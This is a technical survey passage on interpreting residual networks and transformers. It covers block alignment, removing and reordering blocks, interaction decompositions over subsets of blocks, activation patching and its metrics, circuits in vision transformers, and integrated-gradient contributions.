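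### Residual Alignment

If the blocks refine the same features, their Jacobians might resemble each other. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, compared the Jacobians of the branches, leaving out the skip connections, and found four regularities:

- An image's activations after successive blocks are equally spaced along a straight line.
- The leading singular vectors of different blocks align, and the input directions also align with the output directions.
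- In fully connected networks, each branch Jacobian has a rank no higher than the number of classes, so it responds to at most that many independent directions.
- The largest singular value of a branch is inversely proportional to the block's depth, roughly $1/i$ for block $i$ once the pattern begins.

The equal spacing follows from the other three in a simple case. Suppose there are two classes and every branch acts only on a single shared direction, with singular value $1/i$ at block $i$. Block $i$ then multiplies the activations' component along that direction by $1 + 1/i$ and leaves the other components unchanged. If the component starts at 2, it becomes 4, 6 and 8, increasing by 2 each time. If every singular value were 0.5 instead, it would go from 2 to 3, 4.5 and 6.75, and the spacing would grow exponentially.

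Li and Papyan found the pattern in networks of different depths and widths on five image collections, but they trained these networks for 500 epochs with a very strong penalty on large weights, which they say strengthens the alignment. They measured the Jacobians on training images, and warn that other data might give different results. In one 16-block network, the $1/i$ pattern held only for roughly the last ten blocks. Their convolutional networks classified about 87% to 89% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 94% for the ResNet-110 of Jastrzębski and colleagues, so it isn't clear how far the pattern extends to ResNets trained in the usual way.

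Skip connections seem to be necessary for alignment between blocks, which disappeared when Li and Papyan removed the connections. They made this comparison with eight-block networks because they could not train the 16-block version without skip connections.

The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. One theorem shows that the equal spacing follows from the other properties, but only for a pre-activation network with two classes, and it assumes that each correction equals $J_i h_i$ exactly. A Jacobian normally describes how an output changes, not the output itself. If $F(h) = 2h + 5$, the Jacobian $J$ is 2, so at $h = 1$ the product $Jh$ is 2, but $F(1)$ is 7. The assumption therefore fails whenever a branch adds a constant offset, as trained branches usually do.

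The other theorem replaces the branches with freely optimized matrices. For two classes, it shows that one optimal solution has aligned rank-one matrices with equal singular values, which give exponential rather than equal spacing. Li and Papyan attribute this discrepancy to the model describing inputs on the boundary between the classes rather than training images. Neither theorem shows that ordinary training leads to equally spaced activations.

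### Alignment in transformers

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) looked for the same pattern in more than 30 language models. The leading singular vectors of different blocks aligned in trained models but not in untrained ones. Models with stronger alignment also had higher benchmark scores, though this correlation doesn't show that alignment improves performance. The activations were exponentially spaced in most models.

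The paths were straighter than before training but far from straight. Aubry and colleagues rescale every step to length 1 and divide the number of steps by the distance they cover, so a straight line scores 1. The average score was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. In a model with 32 layers, a score of 4.25 means 32 steps cover a distance of about 7.5. If the steps were all at right angles to each other, they would cover about 5.7.

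Fernando and Guitchounts found that the directions a block amplifies most barely overlap with those to which the next block is most sensitive. This seems to conflict with the results of Aubry and colleagues, but Fernando and Guitchounts included the skip connections and compared one block's outputs with the next block's inputs. Aubry and colleagues left out the skip connections and mainly tested whether two blocks connect similar inputs to similar outputs. Both results can hold if the blocks read from one set of directions and write to another. A perturbation would then not pass from one block's most amplified direction to the next block's, and growth would not compound as it does in the ResNet example.

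### Errors that training does not supervise

Refinement suggests that the activations get closer to the right answer at every block. Wang, Wei and Li (2026), in *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks*, point out that standard training gives no direct reason for this. Let $f(x_0)$ be the target for input $x_0$ and $x_i$ the activations after block $i$. The error after each block is

$$\varepsilon_i = \|f(x_0) - x_i\|$$

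Training penalises only the last error, $\varepsilon_N$. An early block may increase the error if that makes a later correction easier.

One theorem shows that a residual network can always have errors that never increase with depth. This is possible mainly because a block that can't improve on the current estimate can output zero and leave it unchanged. The theorem establishes that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

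Wang and colleagues therefore trained networks with a loss at every block, using the same final classifier for each. The table compares this method with standard training for a 24-layer vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Layer | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, loss at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 42.4% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 76.4% |
| 14 | 0.1% | 80.2% |
| 18 | 2.4% | 80.7% |
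| 20 | 12.3% | 80.6% |
| 22 | 49.4% | 79.9% |
| 24 | 76.7% | 79.8% |

With standard training, accuracy stays at chance for about two thirds of the network. As with the logit lens, this shows only that the final classifier can't yet use what those layers compute.

Even training with a loss at every layer does not make predictions improve steadily with depth. Accuracy peaks at layer 18 and then falls by almost a point, while the average loss is lowest at layer 12 and about 20% higher at the last layer.

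## Removing blocks from a trained network

A block's correction can be large, or can lower the loss, without the network's answer depending on it. The direct way to find out is to switch the block off. The researcher multiplies the residual branch by a number $m_k$, which is normally 1:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_k + m_k F_k(x_k)\big)$$

Setting $m_k = 0$ removes the correction, but the skip connection still carries the block's input to the next block. The researcher runs the rest of the network without retraining and compares its output with the original network's. In a downsampling block, the projection on the skip connection stays in place so that the maps are the right size for the later blocks.

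### The many-paths view

Veit and colleagues ran this test in 2016 to support their view of a residual network as a collection of many paths. For three pre-activation blocks, substituting each block's rule into the next gives

$$x_4 = x_1 + F_1(x_1) + F_2\big(x_1 + F_1(x_1)\big) + F_3\Big(x_1 + F_1(x_1) + F_2\big(x_1 + F_1(x_1)\big)\Big)$$

At each block, a signal can go through the residual branch or bypass it, so a network with three blocks has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and removing one block removes half of them.

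If the branches only multiplied their input by constants $a$, $b$ and $c$, the output would have exactly one term for each path:

$$(1+a)(1+b)(1+c)\,x_1 = (1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc)\,x_1$$

Real branches contain ReLUs, and applying $F_3$ to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. The eight paths therefore don't have eight separate outputs. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived an expansion for branches multiplied by a factor $\lambda$. For two blocks it begins

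$$x + \lambda\big(F_1(x) + F_2(x)\big) + \lambda^2 F_2'(x)\,F_1(x) + \dots$$

The last term shown applies the Jacobian of block 2 to the correction from block 1, so it exists only when both blocks are present. Dherin and Munn regard the expansion as confirming the ensemble view, though they note that the analogy is not exact because the paths share weights.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

In their main test, Veit and colleagues removed one block at a time from a 54-block ResNet (110 layers), trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, and measured the test error. For comparison, they removed single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that they could remove any layer.

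Removing any VGG layer reduced accuracy to chance, but removing a block from the ResNet made no noticeable difference, except at the downsampling blocks, where the error rose modestly. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results, with a larger effect at the downsampling blocks.

Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by the number of paths, since a deletion leaves half the paths in a ResNet but breaks the only path in VGG. A simpler explanation is that the stream still holds the same channels in the same places without the deleted block's correction, so if that correction was small, the next block receives almost its usual input. In VGG, the next layer receives activations meant for a different layer. Iterative refinement predicts the same tolerance, so deleting single blocks can't distinguish between these accounts.

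When Veit and colleagues removed several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly with the number removed, as it does when an ensemble loses members. The error was about 6% for the intact network and about 20% with ten blocks removed, and performance dropped severely with 20 removed. Removing ten blocks leaves $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or about a thousandth (the paper gives a millionth). The smooth rise is weak evidence that the network behaves like an ensemble, because small errors accumulating from block to block could also cause it.

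They also swapped random pairs of blocks whose feature maps were the same size. A swap can put a late block before an early one, and it creates paths that never existed during training. The error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. Blocks in the same stage must therefore be able to work, to some extent, on each other's inputs.

### Short paths and the gradient

More than 95% of paths through the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 branches. To find out which path lengths matter during training, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole network, then sent the gradient back through the branches of $k$ randomly chosen blocks and the skip connections of the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each $k$ and recorded the size of the gradient that reached the input.

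The gradient through a path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of branches on that path. Multiplying the average gradient size at each path length by the number of paths of that length showed that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all paths. This product is an estimate, since gradients from different paths can reinforce or cancel each other.

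Training a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks in each batch, which keeps the paths short, gave an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. The difference was not significant, so long paths seem unnecessary for training this network.

Veit and colleagues use the same finding to explain the deletion results. After $d$ deletions from $n$ blocks, the share of paths through $x$ branches that survive is

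$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves 34% of the paths that pass through 5 branches, 1.5% of those through 17, and 0.035% of those through 27, so short paths are more likely to survive. But a path's gradient measures how strongly it affects training, which may not match how much it contributes to the trained network's output.

### Networks that tolerate less

The 54-block network may have had many more blocks than CIFAR-10 requires. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, ran a related test on networks of several depths. They reset one block's weights to their values from before training, instead of setting a branch to zero. The table gives the average error over all blocks except the first of each stage.

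| Network | CIFAR-10, intact | CIFAR-10, one block reset | ImageNet, intact | ImageNet, one block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 31.7% | 32.4% |

Resetting a block did more damage in shallower networks and on the harder task. In ResNet-18, many blocks that were dispensable on CIFAR-10 were important on ImageNet. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually dispensable blocks in a ResNet-152 at once, the network performed poorly, although they found another grouping that let them reset about half the layers with much less damage.

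Vision transformers also vary in how well they tolerate block removal. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* reported in 2021 that one could remove any single block except the first without much loss, and that larger models withstood more removals. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a less tolerant ViT, which lost 7 percentage points of accuracy after one removal and fell to 3.3% after four. DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe, withstood about twice as many removals. The two models have the same number of paths, so path count can't explain the difference. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reported that ResNet is much more fragile than ViT-B, although ViT-B's own accuracy approached zero once a third of its blocks were gone.

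Language models also keep working when layers are removed, though less accurately. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing layer 5, 13 or 15 alone from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4% respectively. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17.0% sum of the separate increases.

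### Splitting the output over every subset of blocks

Deleting blocks one at a time can't reveal their joint effects. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore ran two ResNets with every possible combination of blocks switched on and off, and split the output into the effects of single blocks and of groups.

Suppose a network has two blocks, and its score for "dog" is 1 with both off, 3 with only the first on, 2 with only the second on, and 7 with both on. The first block's individual effect is 3 − 1 = 2, and the second's is 2 − 1 = 1. Together with the starting score of 1, these effects account for 4 of the 7. The remaining 3 is the joint effect, which appears only when both blocks are on.

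For any set $S$ of blocks, let $v(S)$ be the output with exactly those blocks on. The effect of the set as a group is

$$\Delta_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of blocks in $S$. For the pair above, this is 7 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 3. Adding the effects of all subsets, including the empty one, always gives back the full network's output. This is an algebraic identity, so the exact reconstruction that Yan and colleagues report confirms that their code works but reveals nothing about the network.

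ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and therefore 256 subsets of blocks, which they ran on 10,000 ImageNet images. ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and 65,536 subsets, which they ran on 1,000 images.

Yan and colleagues first tried averaging the subsets' outputs, as in an ordinary ensemble. The average matched the full network's top class on only 0.6% of images with ResNet-18 and 2.5% with ResNet-34. This rules out a literal reading of "ensemble", but they say it doesn't challenge the path view, and Veit and colleagues had not claimed that the subset outputs average to the network's answer. The average also gives heavy weight to badly damaged networks, since 64% of ResNet-18's subsets leave out at least half the blocks.

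### Interactions among five or ten blocks

To see how large the interacting groups are, Yan and colleagues squared the effects and summed them by group size. This measure of interaction strength peaked at groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. Groups of one to three blocks accounted for about 14% of the total in ResNet-18 and 0.1% in ResNet-34.

Part of this pattern comes from counting, because there are more groups of middling size. Yan and colleagues therefore also averaged the squared effects within each size, and larger groups still tended to have stronger effects. But that correction leaves out something else. The effect of a group of $k$ blocks adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs, so irregularities in those outputs build up with $k$. If all the outputs were independent random numbers with the same spread, the expected strength at size $k$ in a network of $L$ blocks would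 be proportional to

$$\binom{L}{k}\,2^k$$

With eight blocks, random outputs would give the largest shares at sizes five and six, each with 27% of the total. The measured share at size five in ResNet-18 is also 27%. With 16 blocks, random outputs would give a peak at size eleven, and the measured peak is at ten. The peaks are therefore poor evidence that these networks organise their computation in groups of five or ten blocks. They do show that the outputs are far from a sum of separate contributions from each block.

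The effects also cancel each other heavily. Yan and colleagues ranked the groups by the size of their effect on all the class scores and added up the effects of the strongest half. In ResNet-18, the sum had the same top class as the full network for 88% of images. In ResNet-34, the strongest half held 98% of the interaction strength but gave the same top class for only 0.6% of images. Leaving out just one effect, that of all 16 blocks as a group, reduced agreement to 2.1%. In this decomposition, other effects may almost entirely offset a large one, so an effect's size doesn't measure how much it contributes to the answer.

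Weaker corrections from the branches should reduce the blocks' joint effects. Yan and colleagues proved that, for smooth branches multiplied by $\lambda$, the joint effect of $k$ blocks is at most proportional to $\lambda^k$. When they multiplied ResNet-18's branches by 0.1, the average group size, weighted by strength, fell from 5.0 to 1.1, but the network gave its original answer for only 0.1% of images. At 0.8, it gave its original answer for 73% of images, and the average group size hardly changed. A few small terms of an expansion would therefore not describe the trained network.

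### Whether the network routes its inputs

Networks with explicit routing use a learned rule to select which parts process each input. For example, *BlockDrop* (2017) skips different residual blocks for different images. Yan and colleagues argue that standard ResNets route inputs implicitly, because different groups of blocks dominate for different images even though every block runs.

They tested this on 10,000 labelled images by listing the strongest interactions for each one. They measured the overlap between two images' lists as the number of interactions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 1 means identical lists, and random lists of the same length would have an overlap of about 0.07. The table gives the results for the strongest 13% of interactions, ranked either by their effect on all 1,000 class scores or by their effect on the score of the predicted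 class.

| Network | Ranked by effect on | Overlap, same class | Overlap, different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | All scores | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| ResNet-18 | Predicted class | 0.420 | 0.325 |
| ResNet-34 | All scores | 0.864 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-34 | Predicted class | 0.338 | 0.295 |

For all scores, the lists are nearly the same for every image and differ only slightly between classes. The class difference is real, since it almost disappears when the class labels are shuffled. Harder images did not involve noticeably more interactions or larger groups.

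An image's class matters more when the ranking uses the score for the predicted class. In ResNet-18, finding the image with the most similar list of 32 interactions identified the correct class 24% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Some of this gap may come from the choice of score, because two photographs of dogs are usually both ranked by the "dog" score, while a dog and a car are ranked by different scores. Ranking every image by the same fixed score would test this.

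"Routing" is too strong a word for these results. In almost any nonlinear network, the joint effects of the parts change with the input, even if nothing in the network directs inputs anywhere. The strongest interactions also can't be "experts" in the usual sense, because none of them can run on its own, and in ResNet-34 even half of them together don't give the network's answer. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues call the routing interpretation limited and describe a class-related variation around a shared core, which fits the evidence better than their abstract does.

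### How a dispensable block can have strong joint effects

Suppose a network of three blocks outputs 10 when at least two blocks are on, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one block from the full network doesn't change the output, so each block looks dispensable. No block has an effect on its own, but each of the three pairs has a joint effect of 10. The group of three has an effect of 10 − 30 = −20, which brings the total to 10.

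Deleting a block from the full network removes every effect that involves it. For the first block in this example, these are the effects of two pairs (10 each) and of the group of three (−20), which add up to 0. A small change after a deletion therefore means that the effects involving the block add up to nearly zero, whatever their individual sizes. This is one reason the results of Veit and colleagues and of Yan and colleagues are compatible. The other is that their networks differ, since Veit and colleagues used 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 and Yan and colleagues used 8 or 16 on ImageNet.

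Two blocks can have a joint effect because they are redundant, not only because they cooperate. If they do the same job, and the output is 10 with either or both on and 0 with neither, each has an individual effect of 10 and their joint effect is −10. A strong interaction can therefore be a sign that deleting one of the blocks is harmless.

### Activations that later blocks never met

The main objection to removing a block is that the later blocks then receive activations that did not occur in training. If the network's output changes, the missing information may be the cause, or the later blocks may be processing the unfamiliar input poorly. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing.

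Replacing a branch's output with zero can give later blocks inputs especially unlike those they received in training. Suppose a branch adds 3.1 to a channel when the image shows a dog and 2.9 when it shows a cat. Replacing its output with 0 removes the difference between dogs and cats, but it also removes a constant of about 3 that the later blocks were trained with. Replacing the output with its average, 3, removes only the difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

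To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the replacement constant that does the least damage. They tested it on attention heads and feed-forward steps in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to name the right person. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% of the damage that zero did and 33% of the damage that the average did. Most of the importance these components appeared to have under zeroing therefore came from the choice of replacement.

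Fixing units at zero sometimes does less damage than fixing them at their average. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports this result for networks that applied a ReLU to these units, which makes zero a common value. A branch output doesn't pass through a ReLU before the addition, so the result may not carry over to whole blocks.

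The objection about unfamiliar activations matters much less when removing a block does no harm. If the network still gives the right answer, it did not need that block's information as long as the other blocks were present. Zhang and colleagues also found that blocks that tolerated a reset to their initial weights tolerated new random weights too, so single blocks can be dispensable even when their output isn't set to zero. Removing a downsampling block has a greater effect, which is harder to interpret because the later blocks then receive the output of a projection that was never used alone in training.

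The objection is more serious for the subset decomposition, which measures every effect from the network with all branches off, the state furthest from normal operation. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies the same formula to input variables instead of blocks and shows how the baseline can create interactions. For example, the function $(p-2)(q-3)$ equals 1 at $p=3$ and $q=4$. With baselines of 2 for $p$ and 3 for $q$, the only effect is a joint effect of 1. With a baseline of 1 for both, the starting value is 2, the individual effects are −4 and −3, and the joint effect is 6. The same function now has large terms that mostly cancel, much like those in ResNet-34. Yan and colleagues used a baseline of zero throughout, so repeating their analysis with each branch's average output would help to show how much of the cancellation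 comes from the baseline.

We can also start from the full network and measure how much the score drops when blocks are removed. *shapiq* (2024), which presents software for computing interactions, calls this the Co-Möbius transform. In the earlier two-block case, removing the first block lowers the score by 5 and removing the second lowers it by 4, whereas switching on only the first raised it by 2 and switching on only the second raised it by 1. The effects of single blocks and pairs then depend only on networks with at most two blocks missing, where the later blocks receive activations closer to those they received in training.

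## Replacing activations and measuring contributions to the output

Removing a block gives the later blocks activations unlike those they received in training. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing activations with ones the network produced for another input. When the two inputs are a clean image and a perturbed copy of it, patching can show which differences between their activations change the network's output.

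### Patching in both directions

The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the clean image and save its activations.
2. Run it on the perturbed image and save those activations too.
3. Run it again on one of the two images, but replace the chosen activations with those saved from the other image. The later layers then compute as usual.

Denoising puts clean activations into the perturbed run to test whether they are enough to restore the clean answer. Noising does the reverse, testing whether perturbed activations put into the clean run are enough to break that answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide written mainly for language models, uses these terms.

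Restoring a channel's clean activation in a perturbed run can give a different result from switching that channel off in a clean run. Suppose a network outputs "dog" only when channels A and B are both active, and the perturbation switches both off. Restoring A alone doesn't bring the output back, because B is still off, but switching A off in the clean run removes it. If either channel were enough for "dog", restoring A would bring the output back, but switching A off in the clean run would change nothing. A researcher who patches one channel at a time in only one of these directions can therefore miss both channels.

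The usual measure of success is the restored share:

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{perturbed}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{perturbed}}}$$

Here $m$ is usually a logit difference, which is the correct class's logit (its score before the softmax) minus the logit of the wrong class predicted for the perturbed image. If the difference is 4 for the clean image, −2 for the perturbed one and 1 after patching, the restored share is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. When perturbed activations are patched into the clean run, the same formula gives the share that remains.

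As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, the share is hard to interpret when the denominator is close to zero, and it can fall below 0 or exceed 1. This matters for attacks that fail. If an attack lowers the logit difference from 4 on the clean image to 3.9, and patching raises it to 4.2, the restored share is 3, although almost nothing needed restoring. Reporting the three logit differences alongside the share avoids this confusion.

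### Why replacing the whole stream locates nothing

Replacing all the activations after a block with their clean values makes the rest of the run identical to the clean run, because everything later in the network depends only on those activations. The restored share is therefore 1 after every block, whichever block the perturbation affected most.

In a network without skip connections, replacing a layer's output replaces everything the next layer receives. In a residual network, replacing a block's branch output replaces only part of what the next block receives, because the skip connection carries the rest. For example, suppose an activation enters a block at 2 for the clean image and at 1.5 for the perturbed one. The branch adds 1 and 0.2 respectively, so the block outputs 3 and 1.7. Replacing the perturbed block output with the clean one restores the full 3. Replacing only the branch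 output gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is 0.5 too low because the skip connection still carries the perturbed input.

Whole-stream patches are still useful for checking the code, since anything less than full recovery indicates a mistake. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) used them as positive controls by replacing complete block outputs, while its main tests targeted individual branches. The study made seven separate replacements for each of 25,820 perturbed inputs that had changed the network's prediction. It counted recovery of the clean prediction separately from recovery of the correct answer, because some of the clean predictions were wrong.

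A successful branch patch doesn't show that the damage began in that branch. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a clean activation from a late component was computed from clean versions of everything before it. If a perturbation disrupts block 3 and block 12 depends on block 3, restoring the branch output of block 12 can correct the answer even though block 12 worked normally.

Replacing channels or image regions is also useful, but replacing a region can cause the same problem as replacing the whole stream. For example, a one-pixel change affects at most a 3 × 3 patch of positions after a 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 1. Restoring that patch in every channel removes every difference between the two runs, so the output is certain to recover.

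To test whether background noise causes a wrong answer, one can restore only the background activations. In the last stage of ResNet-50, this may also restore clean information about the object, because the receptive fields are large. The test is easier to interpret in an earlier stage, with a region of equal size elsewhere as a control.

### Choosing a metric

The same restored share can come from quite different changes in the scores:

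| Run | Dog | Cat | Truck | Dog minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Perturbed | 5 | 7 | 1 | −2 |
| Patched | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The restored share is 0.5, but the network now predicts "truck", and the score for "dog" is lower than before the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the network can improve the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's high score. They recommend also checking each answer's score separately.

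They still trust the logit difference more than probability or accuracy. The same change in the logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts. With two classes, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 raises the probability of the correct class by less than 2 percentage points, but raising it from −1 to 1 raises the probability by 46 points. Accuracy is worse for a first search because it ignores every improvement that doesn't change the top answer, so all the credit can go to whichever component happens to change it.

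Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show this with GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to name the right person. Earlier work had identified two attention heads that reduce the correct name's score. Replacing one name in the sentence had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda therefore missed one of the two heads when they measured probability, but found both when they measured the logit difference.

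### Choosing a perturbation

How the input is changed determines which components patching can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of changing a sentence about the leader of Germany to one about the leader of the United States. Patching between the two can locate components that distinguish the leaders, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country, because this is true of both sentences.

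Zhang and Nanda compared adding strong random noise to the embeddings of a sentence's key words with swapping those words for similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum". When they looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. In the name task, restoring one group of attention heads gave a restored share of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings because it never received such inputs in training.

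They therefore recommend swaps where possible. An adversarial image may be more like the noisy sentence, since its pixels look ordinary but its activations may not resemble those of any photograph. Patching its activations can show how the attack works, but not necessarily how the network recognises a dog. A photograph with the dog removed is a better comparison for studying recognition.

Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring several neighbouring layers together had a larger effect than the summed effects of patching each layer separately. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. A joint patch therefore measures the effect of the whole group, which researchers can't divide among the layers.

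### Patching between clean and adversarial images

Published patching studies of clean and adversarial images in ResNets are scarce. The closest method comes from *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024), which covers convolutional networks. It replaces selected channels of the clean image's feature maps with the same channels from the adversarial image, then runs the rest of the network. It records whether the predicted class changes and how far the class scores move:

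$$\|z^{\Phi} - z\|_2$$

where $z$ holds the original scores and $z^{\Phi}$ the scores after the replacement. This distance doesn't show which class gained, so a large value can also mean that the network became more confident in the correct answer.

Such tests need a comparison with randomly chosen channels. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes one for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although it amplifies or zeroes activations instead of patching them. Amplifying filters associated with a target class switched the prediction to that class 69.6 percentage points more often than amplifying random filters. Zeroing eight filters associated with an image's own class disrupted correct classifications 34.7 points more often overall than zeroing random ones, but only 4.7 points more often for images of deer.

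A patching study of a ResNet could test which differences in a propagation map affect the network's prediction. It would restore each branch output in turn, for both successful attacks and failed attacks of the same size.

### Circuits in vision transformers

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (April 2026) used patching to search vision transformers for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. They treated each attention head and feed-forward step as a component, and each route from one component's output to a later component's input as a connection.

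For the altered images, they used photographs in which software had cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. The input to component $v$ is then

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds to the residual stream for the original image and $r_u(\tilde x)$ is what it adds for the image without the object. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 for connections in the circuit and 0 for the rest. This avoids the whole-stream trap because each connection carries the output of only one component.

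The search replaces each connection's signal in turn and leaves the connection out of the circuit if the target class's logit difference hardly changes. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified images for each class, then measured the finished circuit's accuracy on images of that class.

In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections gave nearly perfect accuracy. They were about a tenth the size of similarly accurate circuits from EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each connection's effect by averaging gradients over several steps. EAP, which uses a single gradient, did little better than removing connections at random.

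Accuracy on the target class is a lenient test, because a circuit that answered "zebra" to every image would score 100% on zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by combining the circuits of two classes and testing whether the combined circuit can tell them apart. It is also unclear how many classes the paper covers, since the main text mentions every ImageNet class but the appendix lists search thresholds for only 20.

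Repeating the search with different images of the same class gave different circuits. Their overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of equal size would therefore share 75% to 89% of their connections. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the network, but they note that small differences early in the search can build up, so some of the variation may come from the method.

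They then tested a practical use on OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. Writing a misleading word across a photograph can make the model name the word instead of the object. They searched for the circuit that carries this effect and subtracted the typical change that the text causes at its components. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on the attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%.

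The researchers chose the strength of the correction to reduce the attack's success by 90%, so that drop is less impressive than it looks. The small loss of accuracy on clean images, from 57.0% to 55.8%, is more informative. Applying the correction to the same number of connections outside the circuit didn't reduce the attack's success until it had badly damaged the model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the circuit matters for the attack.

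The circuit may not be a complete explanation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) does similar work on video, analysing a circuit in a video vision transformer.

### How integrated gradients assign contributions

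Patching every channel separately takes one run per channel, or 2,048 runs for the last block of ResNet-50. Gradient methods can estimate all the effects together. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODEC, which uses gradient methods to estimate how much each channel contributes to the top logit, the score of the class the network predicts.

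Their standard estimate uses integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline image $x'$ and moves to the actual image $x$ in ten small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in an activation by that activation's current effect on the score, and then adds up the results. With infinitely small steps, the contribution of activation $h_j$ to the score $y$ is

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

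where $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. Adding the contributions at all positions of a feature map gives one number for the channel.

A simpler estimate multiplies the activation by the gradient at the actual image, but this can fail when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score equals the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the activation is 3, the gradient is zero, so the simpler estimate is also zero. Integrated gradients, starting from 0, include the earlier rise and give the correct contribution of 1.

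The contributions also add up to the total change in the score:

$$\sum_j C_j = y(x) - y(x')$$

This property, called completeness, holds for the whole stream but not for a single branch, because the skip connection carries part of the score past the branch. Melander and colleagues point this out for vision transformers, where removing a whole attention or feed-forward layer from one block reduced performance by only about 10%.

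### Why an active channel can lower the score

Suppose the activations of two channels rise from 0, the first to 2 and the second to 5. Each unit of the first raises the score for "dog" by 3, and each unit of the second lowers it by 0.4. The first channel therefore contributes +6 and the second −2, even though the second is more active. The second might respond to a feature that is more common in cats. Its feature map shows only the activation of 5, not whether the channel raises or lowers the score.

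Melander and colleagues computed contributions in ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In early blocks, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions tended to lower it strongly at others. This link weakened with depth, so later channels were more likely to mainly raise or mainly lower the score. They suggest that early channels need both effects to remove correlations between neighbouring edges and textures, but they didn't test this explanation.

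At every depth, contributions were also sparser than activations, meaning that fewer channels accounted for most of the total. Sparsity increased through the network. The measure they used, the Hoyer index, is usually written for $n$ channels as

$$\frac{\sqrt n - \|c\|_1/\|c\|_2}{\sqrt n - 1}$$

where $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute contributions and $\|c\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 0 when all channels contribute equally and 1 when only one contributes.

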